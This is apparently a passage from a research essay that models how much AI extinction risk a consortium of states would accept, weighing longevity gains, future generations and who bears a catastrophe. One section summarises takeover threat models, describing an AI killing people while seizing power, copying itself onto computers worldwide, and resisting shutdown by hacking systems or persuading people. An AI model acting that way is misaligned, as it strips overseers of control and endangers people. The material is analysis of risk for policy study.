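The results are much less reassuring in the last column of the table, where AI halves mortality. Even the most risk-averse people then accept an extinction risk of over 25 percent. Extra income matters less to people as they get richer, but Jones points out that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so people have to weigh the years they might gain against those they might lose.

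Most of the 25 percent comes from how Jones values longer lives. At his discount rate of 1 percent and a mortality rate of 1 percent, the years a person can expect to live are worth 50 present years. If mortality halves, they are worth almost 67. A 25 percent chance of dying at launch reduces that to 50, so a person who cared only about length of life would be indifferent to launching at that risk.

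Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who already exist matter. For them, he says, developing superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because all of them will eventually die without it. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. Successful superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the probability of extinction is *x*, launching increases the expected length of life when

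(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. This is the acceptable risk from earlier in disguise. The possible loss is 40 years, the possible gain is 1,360, and 1,360/1,400 is 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the average remaining life from 40 to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If it also made each of those years twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise to 67 percent.

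Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 percent risk. The model compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. It also leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. It does show that self-interest could do little to restrain a consortium whose members believed that AI would let them live for centuries and that they couldn't make it safer by waiting.

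### How long would they wait?

Waiting has a cost in Bostrom's models because people keep dying of other causes. He sets this background mortality, *m*, at 2.5 percent a year to match the 40 years of remaining life. If safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *λ*, people who want the longest expected life should launch when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = *m*/(*m* + *λ*) × 97%

This rule has the same form as the one for a sole developer in the previous section, except that mortality replaces impatience. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a technology that starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Each cell gives the best delay and the risk remaining at launch.

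| Share of the risk removed each year | Only length of life counts | Later years discounted at 3% | 3% discount, life after success twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None, 50% | 29 years, 37% | None, 50% |
| 10% | 9 years, 19% | 11 years, 15% | 7 years, 25% |
| 50% | 3.9 years, 3.4% | 3.9 years, 3.2% | 3.2 years, 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years, 1.0% | 1.7 years, 1.0% | 1.5 years, 1.7% |

The speed of safety research makes the most difference. If it removes half of the remaining risk each year, selfish people would wait almost four years, reducing the risk of extinction from 50 to about 3 percent. If it removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, they may launch without waiting, at a 50 percent risk. So a consortium's caution depends partly on whether its members believe the research is working.

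Discounting lengthens the wait here, although it shortened the wait for the sole developer in the previous section. Members stand to gain mostly distant years, which discounting makes much less valuable, but the years they could lose are near. If life after success would also be better, discounting also has an opposing effect, because impatient people want that better life sooner. When the improvement is large enough, this effect is stronger and discounting leads to an earlier launch.

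A better life after success also shortens the wait, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety research that removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people would wait for the risk to fall to 34 percent even if life after success were infinitely good. They could lose that life by launching too early, and their only reason to hurry is that they might die before it begins.

Bostrom also allows the speed of safety research to change over time. He expects it to be fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help, and to slow once they solve the easier problems. In most of the cases he examines, people would do best to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to what MacAskill wants from a joint project.

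He also mentions the opposite danger, that an international body with broad control over timing might put off the launch forever. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait another few decades, by which time a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. This would protect everyone from extinction by AI but deny the old and the sick everywhere a cure they might have been willing to gamble for.

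### Would people want this bargain?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today and measures their interests almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives. Most people also want other things, such as for humanity to continue. He suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

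If Häggström is right, ordinary citizens would restrain a consortium more than Bostrom's numbers imply, provided its leaders listened to them. But Häggström offers no survey, and people might answer differently if they or someone they loved were dying.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a developer should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The citizens of MacAskill's nine founding states would fall far short of that majority even if they all voted in favor. Häggström also fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally despite its disclaimers.

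In the online discussion of the paper, its author responded to similar criticism by saying that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to people in the distant future and relatively little to living people in other countries. Some critics replied that governments do plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether humanity survives. The author's claim about governments is a weak defense of the paper as ethics, but if it is accurate, it makes the paper more useful for predicting what a consortium would do.

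Other commenters questioned the assumption that gradual medical progress won't save people who are alive today. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for aging could make it best to wait much longer, perhaps for decades, since most people would still be alive at the end of the delay. He considers such a breakthrough possible but treats it as a variation on his model and doesn't estimate its probability. This suggests that if a consortium used its existing, less dangerous systems to extend people's lives, its self-interested members would have less reason to accept the risk of building the next system.

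Another objection is that the model doesn't account for who gets the extra years. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of extinction can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. One commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Adding up years is harmless when everyone faces the same gamble, but it doesn't show whether a consortium is treating outsiders fairly.

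### Who would gain from the gamble?

Bostrom recognizes that the best time to launch differs from person to person. His formula for length of life puts the acceptable risk at

1 − (years left without AI)/(years left if it succeeds)

Suppose a successful launch would leave everyone, whatever their age, with 60 years to live. A person with 15 years left, like a typical 70-year-old in a rich country, would gain from launching at any extinction risk below 75 percent. A person in their late twenties with 55 years left would gain only if the risk were below about 8 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, launching would raise the older person's expected remaining life from 15 to 42 years and lower the younger person's from 55 to 42.

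If success gave everyone 1,400 years of life, age would hardly matter, because the old would accept a 99 percent risk of extinction and the young 96 percent. The young and the old disagree most when they expect AI to extend life moderately.

The likely members have older populations than the rest of the world, but this gives no general reason to expect rich members to take more risk than poor outsiders would want. According to United Nations estimates, the median age is about 38 in the United States, 45 in Germany and South Korea, and almost 50 in Japan, compared with about 31 worldwide and 19 in Africa. But people in poor countries also tend to die younger, and Bostrom notes that people in rich countries still have more years left on average, though the gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth. The ages of the decision-makers could matter more. A board of 70-year-old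 leaders who thought only of their own survival would accept far more risk than most of their citizens, at home or abroad.

Access to the treatments is likely to divide members from outsiders more sharply. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left, and that success would raise this to 60 for members but only 45 for outsiders, because the treatments would reach outsiders late or cost more than they could afford. Members would accept a risk of up to 33 percent, but outsiders would accept only 11 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, each member could expect to gain eight years and each outsider to lose four. Giving everyone the treatments at the same time would remove this conflict.

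Longer life, the benefit that would tempt members most, may also be the easiest to share with outsiders. On Jones's more cautious assumptions, rich members who expected only higher incomes would refuse extinction risks above a few percent. Outsiders who got none of that income would want them to take no risk at all. The prospect of longer life could persuade the same members to accept a much larger risk, but cures cost little to copy once discovered. Whether outsiders would gain from that gamble would depend heavily on what the consortium charged for its medicines and how soon it let other countries make them.

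## How much does leaving out future generations change the answer?

Outsiders alive today have some power over a consortium. They can refuse to sell it minerals or machinery, bargain for a share of the benefits, sue it or threaten to build a rival. People not yet born can't do any of this, and they can't vote, so the governments on the board lose nothing by ignoring them unless some institution represents them.

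A consortium open to every state would still leave out future people. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that they would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums to be a little more careful, but have no way to make the offer. If the consortium took a risk that killed everyone, there would be no later generation to hold anyone responsible.

### The case for counting possible lives

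In a 1984 thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would end human history.

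On the impersonal view, the loss of possible future lives counts as well. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives, or more than a million for every person alive today. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million of those lives in expectation. He considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

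In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years in settling the surrounding galaxies. He estimates that each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, which can look like an argument for haste. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the lives that are possible, while extinction loses all of them.

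### The person-affecting reply

On a person-affecting view, most of this loss disappears, because people who never exist are not worse off for it. The view also excludes almost everyone who does come to exist later. Bostrom explains in a footnote that any decision with large effects changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, so a world that pauses and a world that presses ahead would soon contain different people. Almost no one born after that point would have been better off under the other choice, because they would not have existed.

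If future generations are left out, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts some 40 years from each living person's life. Bostrom calls that a large disaster, but similar in scale to world poverty and disease. Speed also matters more, because people keep dying while they wait, as in the previous section's models.

People can reject this conclusion without adding up possible lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast project that people share and owe some loyalty to. Others might feel a duty to pass on what they inherited. These views give extinction extra weight, but they don't determine how much.

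### Adding future people to the example

The earlier example had ten members and ninety outsiders. Suppose extinction would also deprive future people of 9,000 units. At 10 units a life, that is nine future people for each living one, far fewer than Bostrom's million.

| Whose outcomes count | Total gain | Total loss | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 members | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| All 100 living people | 140 | 1,000 | 12% |
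| Living and future people, if success does nothing for the future | 140 | 10,000 | 1.4% |
| Living and future people, if success adds 1,000 units to the future | 1,140 | 10,000 | 10% |

In the third row, the members' own choice of 33 percent is 24 times the risk that everyone together would accept. Members who couldn't decide between the two moral views might compromise by giving future people a tenth of their full weight. The acceptable risk would then be about 7 percent, well below the 12 percent for living people alone.

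The third row is calculated as if future people lose nothing when the consortium never goes ahead. But a pandemic or a nuclear war might end humanity first, and a safe superintelligence might prevent that. Suppose the future is worth 10,000 units if it happens, and other dangers have a 10 percent chance of destroying it. If the consortium doesn't go ahead, future people are left with an expected 9,000 units. If it succeeds, it removes the other dangers and adds 1,000 units, which brings the acceptable risk back up to about 10 percent.

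With a hundred times as many future people, the acceptable risk falls to 0.016 percent in the third row but stays at 10 percent in the fourth. Future people, considered alone, would want the consortium to go ahead whenever AI was less likely to end humanity than the dangers it would remove. If those dangers had more than a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, future people would accept a higher risk from AI than the selfish members would, and a consortium that ignored future people would be too cautious.

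### How long should humanity wait?

The table compares pressing ahead with never doing so. If the consortium pauses for only a few years, future people bear only the danger that builds up in those years. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. Each year before launch, there is a probability *b* that something else ends humanity. Launching a superintelligence secures the future if the system is safe and causes extinction if it isn't. The only goal is to maximize the probability that humanity gets through both dangers, which is

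(probability of surviving until launch) × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe at launch. Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the fraction *b*, while safety research makes the second factor larger. Humanity should therefore wait as long as the probability of a safe launch is growing by a bigger percentage each year than *b*, and launch when the two rates are equal. If research reduces *p* at a constant rate *λ*, that happens at

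*p*\* = *b*/(*b* + *λ*)

This is almost the rule selfish people followed in the previous section, except that they compared *λ* with their own death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Someone who dies of cancer during a pause loses everything they hoped to gain from AI. Humanity survives ordinary deaths because new generations are born, so only the danger of extinction counts against waiting.

That danger is hard to estimate. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on climate change, assumed 0.1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over a century. The next table uses that figure for humanity and assumes that the technology starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The middle row could describe a government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of a war destroying its country.

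| Yearly danger the decision-maker counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the death rate of people alive today | 9 years | 19% |
| 1%, the destruction of one country | 17 years | 9% |
| 0.1%, the extinction of humanity | 38 years | 1% |

Actors who care only about their own survival should accept much larger risks than humanity should. If the consortium launched at the time that suited people now alive, humanity would have an 80 percent chance of getting through both dangers. If it waited 38 years, the chance would be 95 percent.

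This gap could make a safety breakthrough harmful. Suppose research has stalled with the risk at 30 percent, which is too high for a selfish developer to launch, and then a new technique cuts the risk to 15 percent. The developer would now launch, although humanity might do better to wait for further improvements. But if the risk had been falling steadily, the same developer would have launched at 19 percent anyway, and the breakthrough would have helped.

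The model also limits how much delay the impersonal view can justify. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten years. Bostrom's 2003 figure is ten million years because it counts the lives forgone when settlement starts later, but not the chance that humanity dies out while it waits. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct without superintelligence, so even a very risky launch is better than a permanent ban.

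### Is the future really that large?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes the arithmetic. He notes that humanity can have Bostrom's 10^16 descendants only if it survives for ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the risk of extinction below about 1.6 in a million per century. People who worry about existential risk often put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. A consortium may be able to lower the risk in its own century, but it can't make thousands of later generations equally careful.

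Thorstad therefore recalculates the expected number of future lives with a constant background risk. If ten billion people live in each century, the number is about 40 billion when the risk is 20 percent per century, and about a trillion when it is 1 percent. This greatly affects cost-effectiveness. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that, in the most favorable of their three models, a $250 billion biosecurity program would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. After Thorstad adds a 20 percent background risk and assumes that the program helps only in its own century, a year of life costs $250 to $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities.

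The number of future people may also be small because people are having fewer children. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs.

These corrections remove the astronomical numbers, but smaller numbers can still change a consortium's decision. The next table scales each estimate down to the example with 100 living people. It assumes that each future person would lose as much as a living one and would gain nothing from success.

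| Future people at stake | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 25 billion (low fertility) | 3.4% |
| 40 billion (20% background risk per century) | 2.3% |
| 1 trillion (1% background risk per century) | 0.1% |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's count) | 0.00001% |

Counting even 25 billion future people, about three for each person now alive, would lower the acceptable risk by more than two-thirds. If fertility were low and background risk high, there would be even fewer future people, and the acceptable risk would rise somewhat from that level. Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim that preventing extinction justifies almost any sacrifice, and is a much weaker defense of a consortium that gives future people no weight.

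Thorstad also points out that a high background risk makes preventing any single catastrophe less valuable, because another will probably follow. The main reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubts it. But if it is true, and only superintelligence can end the dangerous period, humanity will have a short future without superintelligence and perhaps an immense one with it. Even taking a very large risk to build it would then be better than never building it.

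A pause could still be worthwhile. With a background risk of 20 percent per century, waiting ten years would reduce the expected value of the future by about 2 percent. The pause would be worth that loss if it lowered AI risk from 10 percent to below 8 percent. If part of the 20 percent comes from AI, the loss would be even smaller.

### Would the future be good?

The impersonal argument also assumes that future lives will be worth living. If there were a 50 percent chance that the future was worth nothing, the expected loss in the example would fall from 9,000 units to 4,500, and the acceptable risk would rise from 1.4 to 2.5 percent. The acceptable risk would return to 12 percent only if bad outcomes cancelled out the good ones, so that the future was worth nothing on average. Bostrom argues that uncertainty about what is valuable is a reason to avoid extinction, since later generations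 may understand the question better. This is persuasive only if they will also be able to correct earlier mistakes.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider it unlikely that a great future would come about as a by-product of self-interest, because so few of the possible outcomes would be great. If they are right, a consortium of selfish members could build a safe superintelligence and then use it to shape a mediocre future. In the example, success gives living people 140 units. If it also made the future 1.6 percent worse than it would be after a pause, future people would lose as much as living people gained, and no risk of extinction would be worth taking. Doubts about how good the future will be can therefore weaken both the case for preventing extinction and the case for pressing ahead.

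### What members might do together

So far we have assumed that members care either only about themselves or about future people as much as an impartial observer would. Real people are probably somewhere in between. If they care even a little about future people, a consortium may be able to do more for them than its members could separately.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and the paper's examples include reducing existential risk. Suppose each of a million people values spending on a private project a thousand times as much as the same spending on a shared one. If they act alone, each spends everything on the private project. If they all agree to fund the shared project instead, it gets a million times what one person could give, so each is a thousand times better off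 by their own standards.

Something similar could happen in a consortium. Suppose each person in the example would mind the loss of the future as much as losing 9 units of their own, one-thousandth of the future's full value. A single member who owned the project and took the whole gain of 50 units would weigh it against 10 units for their own death and 9 for the future, and accept a risk of up to 72 percent. Ten members sharing the 50 units would weigh it against 100 units for their deaths and 90 for the future, and accept up to 21 percent.

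Much of this drop comes from counting more deaths, and that part would happen even if nobody cared about the future. But the small concern for the future also has more influence in the larger group, because the ten members split one prize while each cares about the whole loss of future generations. Without that concern, the single owner would accept a risk of 83 percent and the ten members 33 percent. The concern lowers the owner's figure by about an eighth and the members' by more than a third. If all 100 people decided together, with the same slight concern, they would accept a risk of 7 percent.

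A consortium would need real authority over its members to get this benefit. Each state would prefer that the others be cautious while it gained from moving fast. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that overcome such free-riding, and thinks governments with the power to tax are the best solution available. Binding votes and a common budget might overcome it in a consortium, but a loose partnership that any state could leave to build faster would not.

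The argument also depends on what people want. Forethought notes that people today often seem to spend a fixed share of their income on moral causes, however much good the money does. If states behave the same way, acting together won't make them devote more to the future. Forethought mainly discusses how people might use vast wealth after superintelligence, so it offers no direct evidence about how a board of governments would behave.

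Members might also cooperate on a narrower goal. In Forethought's example, a nationalist who values national benefit a hundred times as much as a universal good would rather cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists than with ten billion people worldwide. If the 766 million people in MacAskill's nine founding states cared a hundred times as much about the founders' prosperity as about humanity's future, they would gain more, by their own standards, from working together to get rich sooner, so closer cooperation would strengthen the case for speed.

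## What changes when the catastrophe stops short of extinction?

A catastrophe that humanity survives might kill mostly outsiders. Self-interest would then give the consortium's members much less reason to be careful than the threat of extinction does.

Deterrence, or whether the members' own loss is big enough to stop them, is easy to confuse with the share of the world's loss that they count. In the running example, success gives each of the ten members 5 units and each of the ninety outsiders 1, while extinction costs each of them 10. The members count only a tenth of the total loss from extinction, but because that tenth includes their own deaths, they refuse any risk above 33 percent.

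Now suppose that in a disaster each member loses 1 unit and each outsider loses 10. The members' total loss falls from 100 units to 10, and they would accept a risk of up to 50/60, or 83 percent. The world's total loss hardly changes (910 units instead of 1,000), so the acceptable risk when everyone is counted is still about 13 percent.

| Catastrophe | Loss per member | Loss per outsider | Share of loss members count | Risk members accept | Risk acceptable if everyone counts |
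|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 | 10 | 10% | 33% | 12% |
| Milder disaster, equal for all | 1 | 1 | 10% | 83% | 58% |
| Disaster mostly among outsiders | 1 | 10 | 1% | 83% | 13% |
| Disaster mostly among members | 10 | 1 | 53% | 33% | 42% |

In the first two rows, the members count the same tenth of the loss but behave very differently, because whether they are deterred depends only on how their own loss compares with their own gain. In the last row, they are more careful than the world as a whole would want, because most of the gain they ignore goes to people who have little to lose.

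Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks. The study compares roles within society rather than countries, so we can't use it to judge which row of the table is most realistic. That depends on where a disaster starts, how far it spreads, how well each state can protect its people and who can shut the AI down.

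### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic can start anywhere and would probably reach every country, but death rates in past pandemics varied widely between countries. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* cites a roughly 40-fold difference. The flu killed about 0.2 percent of the population in Denmark, 4 to 5.8 percent in Kenya and up to 8 percent in one Indian province, although researchers used different methods for the poorer countries. *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries* suggests several possible reasons, including poor access to medical care, crowded housing, malnutrition and other diseases.

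Wealth explains only part of the difference in death rates between countries. In the 1957 flu pandemic, death rates varied 70-fold between countries, and *Severe mortality impact of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Chile* found that measures of development accounted for 35 to 77 percent of the variation. The gap between developing and developed countries was also smaller during COVID-19. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools data from 79 countries, found 136 excess deaths per 100,000 people in developing countries and 68 in developed ones. North America and Europe had higher rates than Asia.

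Losing half as much as outsiders would be enough to make a consortium's members accept more risk. If members lost 5 units each and outsiders lost 10, members would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for extinction.

Vaccines could give members a much larger advantage. In the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, rich countries reached 75 to 80 percent of their people and low-income countries less than 10 percent, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. A consortium with the best AI for designing vaccines might protect its members even sooner. It could also share vaccines with limited harm to its members. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* simulated the pandemic in 152 countries and found that sharing could have greatly reduced deaths in poorer countries while causing limited increases in some donor countries, provided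 the donors vaccinated their most vulnerable people promptly and kept restrictions in place for longer.

Countries' economic losses from COVID-19 moved together more closely than their deaths did. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* calculates that each dollar rich economies spent on vaccinating poorer ones prevented $28 of losses at home and $29 abroad. If that is even roughly right, rich countries had a strong selfish reason to share vaccines early but mostly didn't, so common interests don't guarantee good decisions. A worse pandemic could also spread the economic damage less evenly. *Pandemic risk* describes an extremely severe flu scenario that costs the world over 12 percent of its income but lower-income countries over 50 percent of theirs.

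### A failure of shared infrastructure

The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The consortium's members might suffer first from such a disaster, because they would probably be the earliest to let its systems run their power grids, banks and hospitals. A fault in those systems would harm the members most, which would give the consortium a good reason to test them carefully.

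The more outsiders used the same systems as the members, the more closely their losses would match the members' losses. A country that rented its payment network from the consortium would lose it when the members did, and might wait longer for repairs. A country that used little AI would avoid the direct damage but could still lose trade. Cyberattacks are less predictable, because an attacker can choose the target. If the members kept the best defensive AI for themselves, attackers would have more reason to target outsiders.

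### A partial loss of control

Membership would offer little protection if AI systems seized power completely. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. He thinks that the AIs' industrial growth could make the planet uninhabitable, but that keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month. AIs that cared even slightly about humans might therefore keep them alive. They could still kill huge numbers of people while taking power, especially if they were too weak to win safely otherwise.

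If each death counts as a loss of 10 units and half of all people die, members and outsiders alike, the average loss is 5 units per person. Members would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent, but the limit would be 22 percent if everyone were counted. This calculation leaves out what survivors lose by no longer governing themselves.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. States therefore have a reason to share what they learn about alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons for much the same reason. Such sharing makes the most sense when a disaster that harms one state would also harm the others.

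A failed takeover or a smaller escape might not harm members and outsiders equally. An AI could copy itself onto computers around the world, and states with weak cyber defenses would have the most trouble removing it. It might instead target the members, because their governments would be most able to stop it. Greenblatt considers failed attempts a possible cause of mass deaths in their own right, but nobody has good evidence about where those deaths would occur.

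Much would depend on who can shut the system down. Suppose a system worth 5 units to each consortium member begins to malfunction, and leaving it on would make each member lose 1 unit and each outsider 10. Selfish members would leave it on, because each would lose more by turning it off. Outsiders would be unable to turn it off themselves. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence would resist being turned off in any case, by copying itself, hacking into critical systems or persuading people to leave it running. Control over shutdown would therefore matter most for systems that are dangerous but not yet that capable.

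### A war over the project

A consortium that excluded a major power could also provoke a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI research that still looked harmless, but they think either might risk nuclear war if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The two countries also have another reason to fight in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

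Members and the attacking state would bear the first losses, since the project's data centers are the obvious targets. Neutral countries would suffer from the collapse of trade and, in a nuclear war, perhaps from fallout and failed harvests. So members would have a strong reason to avoid such a war even if most of humanity would survive it.

That reason might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. A consortium might run a similar risk if its members expected the finished system to protect them or if they thought the threat was a bluff.

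### Richer members have more to break

Losses measured in money are often larger in rich countries. An average American who loses 1 percent of their income loses about $850. Someone earning $5,000 who loses 10 percent loses $500 and probably suffers far more. If the ten members in the example were Americans who each lost 1 percent, and the ninety outsiders earned $5,000 each and lost 10 percent, the members would bear 16 percent of the total dollar loss.

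This makes the externality look smaller in dollars, but it doesn't by itself make the members more careful, because their gains are in dollars too. As in Jones's models, wealth makes them more cautious mainly because extra money benefits people less when they are already rich.

The kind of disaster also matters. Saeri and colleagues counted more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, even if nobody died. Their experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. A financial crash could easily cause that much damage in New York or London, and the consortium's members would feel it immediately. A pandemic among poor people might cause far more deaths but less damage to property. Members who had prepared for the first kind of disaster might not have prepared for the second.

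### Would a smaller disaster serve as a warning?

Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An accident that frightened the consortium's members could make them pause at a threshold they would otherwise have crossed. Without such an accident, they might grow complacent, as Rendall and colleagues believe states have about nuclear weapons.

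The warning would harm the members least when the disaster mostly hit outsiders. Suppose everyone loses 1 unit in an accident that leads the consortium to reduce the risk of extinction before its next step. The world comes out ahead if that risk falls by at least 9 percentage points, and the members come out ahead if it falls by at least 7. If each outsider instead loses 10 units, the members still need only a 7-point reduction, but the world needs 80. A consortium that planned to scale up and learn from its mistakes could therefore find the lessons well worth the harm when outsiders suffered most of it.

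Members might also learn less from a distant disaster. They could blame a poor country's hospitals or its outdated software and conclude that their own people were safe.

Replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects few medium-sized disasters to learn from. He argues that people would fight back against an AI that was killing billions, so it would either lose early or have to kill everyone. Defenses can also limit deaths until the defenses collapse. A hospital system, for example, may keep a pandemic's death rate low until it runs out of beds. If Levin is right, a consortium could learn little about how close it was to a fatal accident from the absence of serious ones.

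### How likely is extinction compared with something smaller?

Many surveys don't help answer this question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so its results don't show how much of the risk is extinction. Other surveys use a very low threshold for catastrophe. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further precautions, but a million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, would qualify.

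In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts' estimates of AI risk varied greatly with the severity of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by then, the median estimate was 1 percent if AI progressed slowly and 5 percent if it progressed rapidly.

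The most useful figures on extinction itself come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results appear in the journal article *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Hadshar gives the medians for AI by 2100. The AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent, which implies that about one such catastrophe in four would be an extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent, which implies fewer than one in five. Among the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers, the ratio was about one in twenty.

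Other estimates of the share of catastrophes that would be total or nearly so are much higher. Hadshar also lists older figures from the forecasting site Metaculus (3.99 and 1.9 percent) that imply nearly one in two. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that by March 2026 Metaculus users put extinction or near-extinction from AI at about 3 percent. Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive, or only a few people in captivity, and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of humanity. On those figures, almost four in five catastrophes would be total or nearly so.

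The next table applies these shares to the example, with members losing 1 unit and outsiders 10 in any lesser catastrophe. The last column adds future people, who would lose 9,000 units in an extinction but are assumed to lose nothing in a lesser catastrophe and gain nothing from success.

| Estimate | Share of catastrophes that are extinctions | Risk members accept | Risk acceptable if living and future people count |
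|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring superforecasters | 5% | 78% | 9% |
| All superforecasters | 18% | 66% | 5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 61% | 4% |
| Metaculus | 48% | 49% | 3% |
| Levin | 78% | 38% | 2% |

If only living people count, the acceptable risk stays at 12 or 13 percent in every row, because a disaster among outsiders is nearly as bad for living people as a whole as extinction. The risk acceptable to members depends far more on the mix of disasters, because they have less to fear when they expect more of the disasters to mostly miss them.

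All these shares are rough, because they come from dividing one median by another or from one person's guess, and the thresholds differ. The shares would also vary by type of disaster. The superforecasters thought engineered pathogens had a 0.8 percent chance of killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 but only a 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 80 to 1. For nuclear war, the ratio was 54 to 1. Members would have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war, because it would probably hit their own cities, but less reason to prevent a pandemic if they expected to be vaccinated first.

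A consortium might therefore accept more of one danger to reduce another. For example, it might speed up alignment research by giving more laboratories a model that is also good at designing viruses. If this cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but added two points to the risk of a disaster that falls mostly on outsiders, the members would gain 0.3 units, while living people as a whole would lose 9.6. Counting future people as well, the net gain would be about 80 units, because extinction would be less likely. The selfish choice would then also be the best one for future generations, but it would harm today's outsiders.

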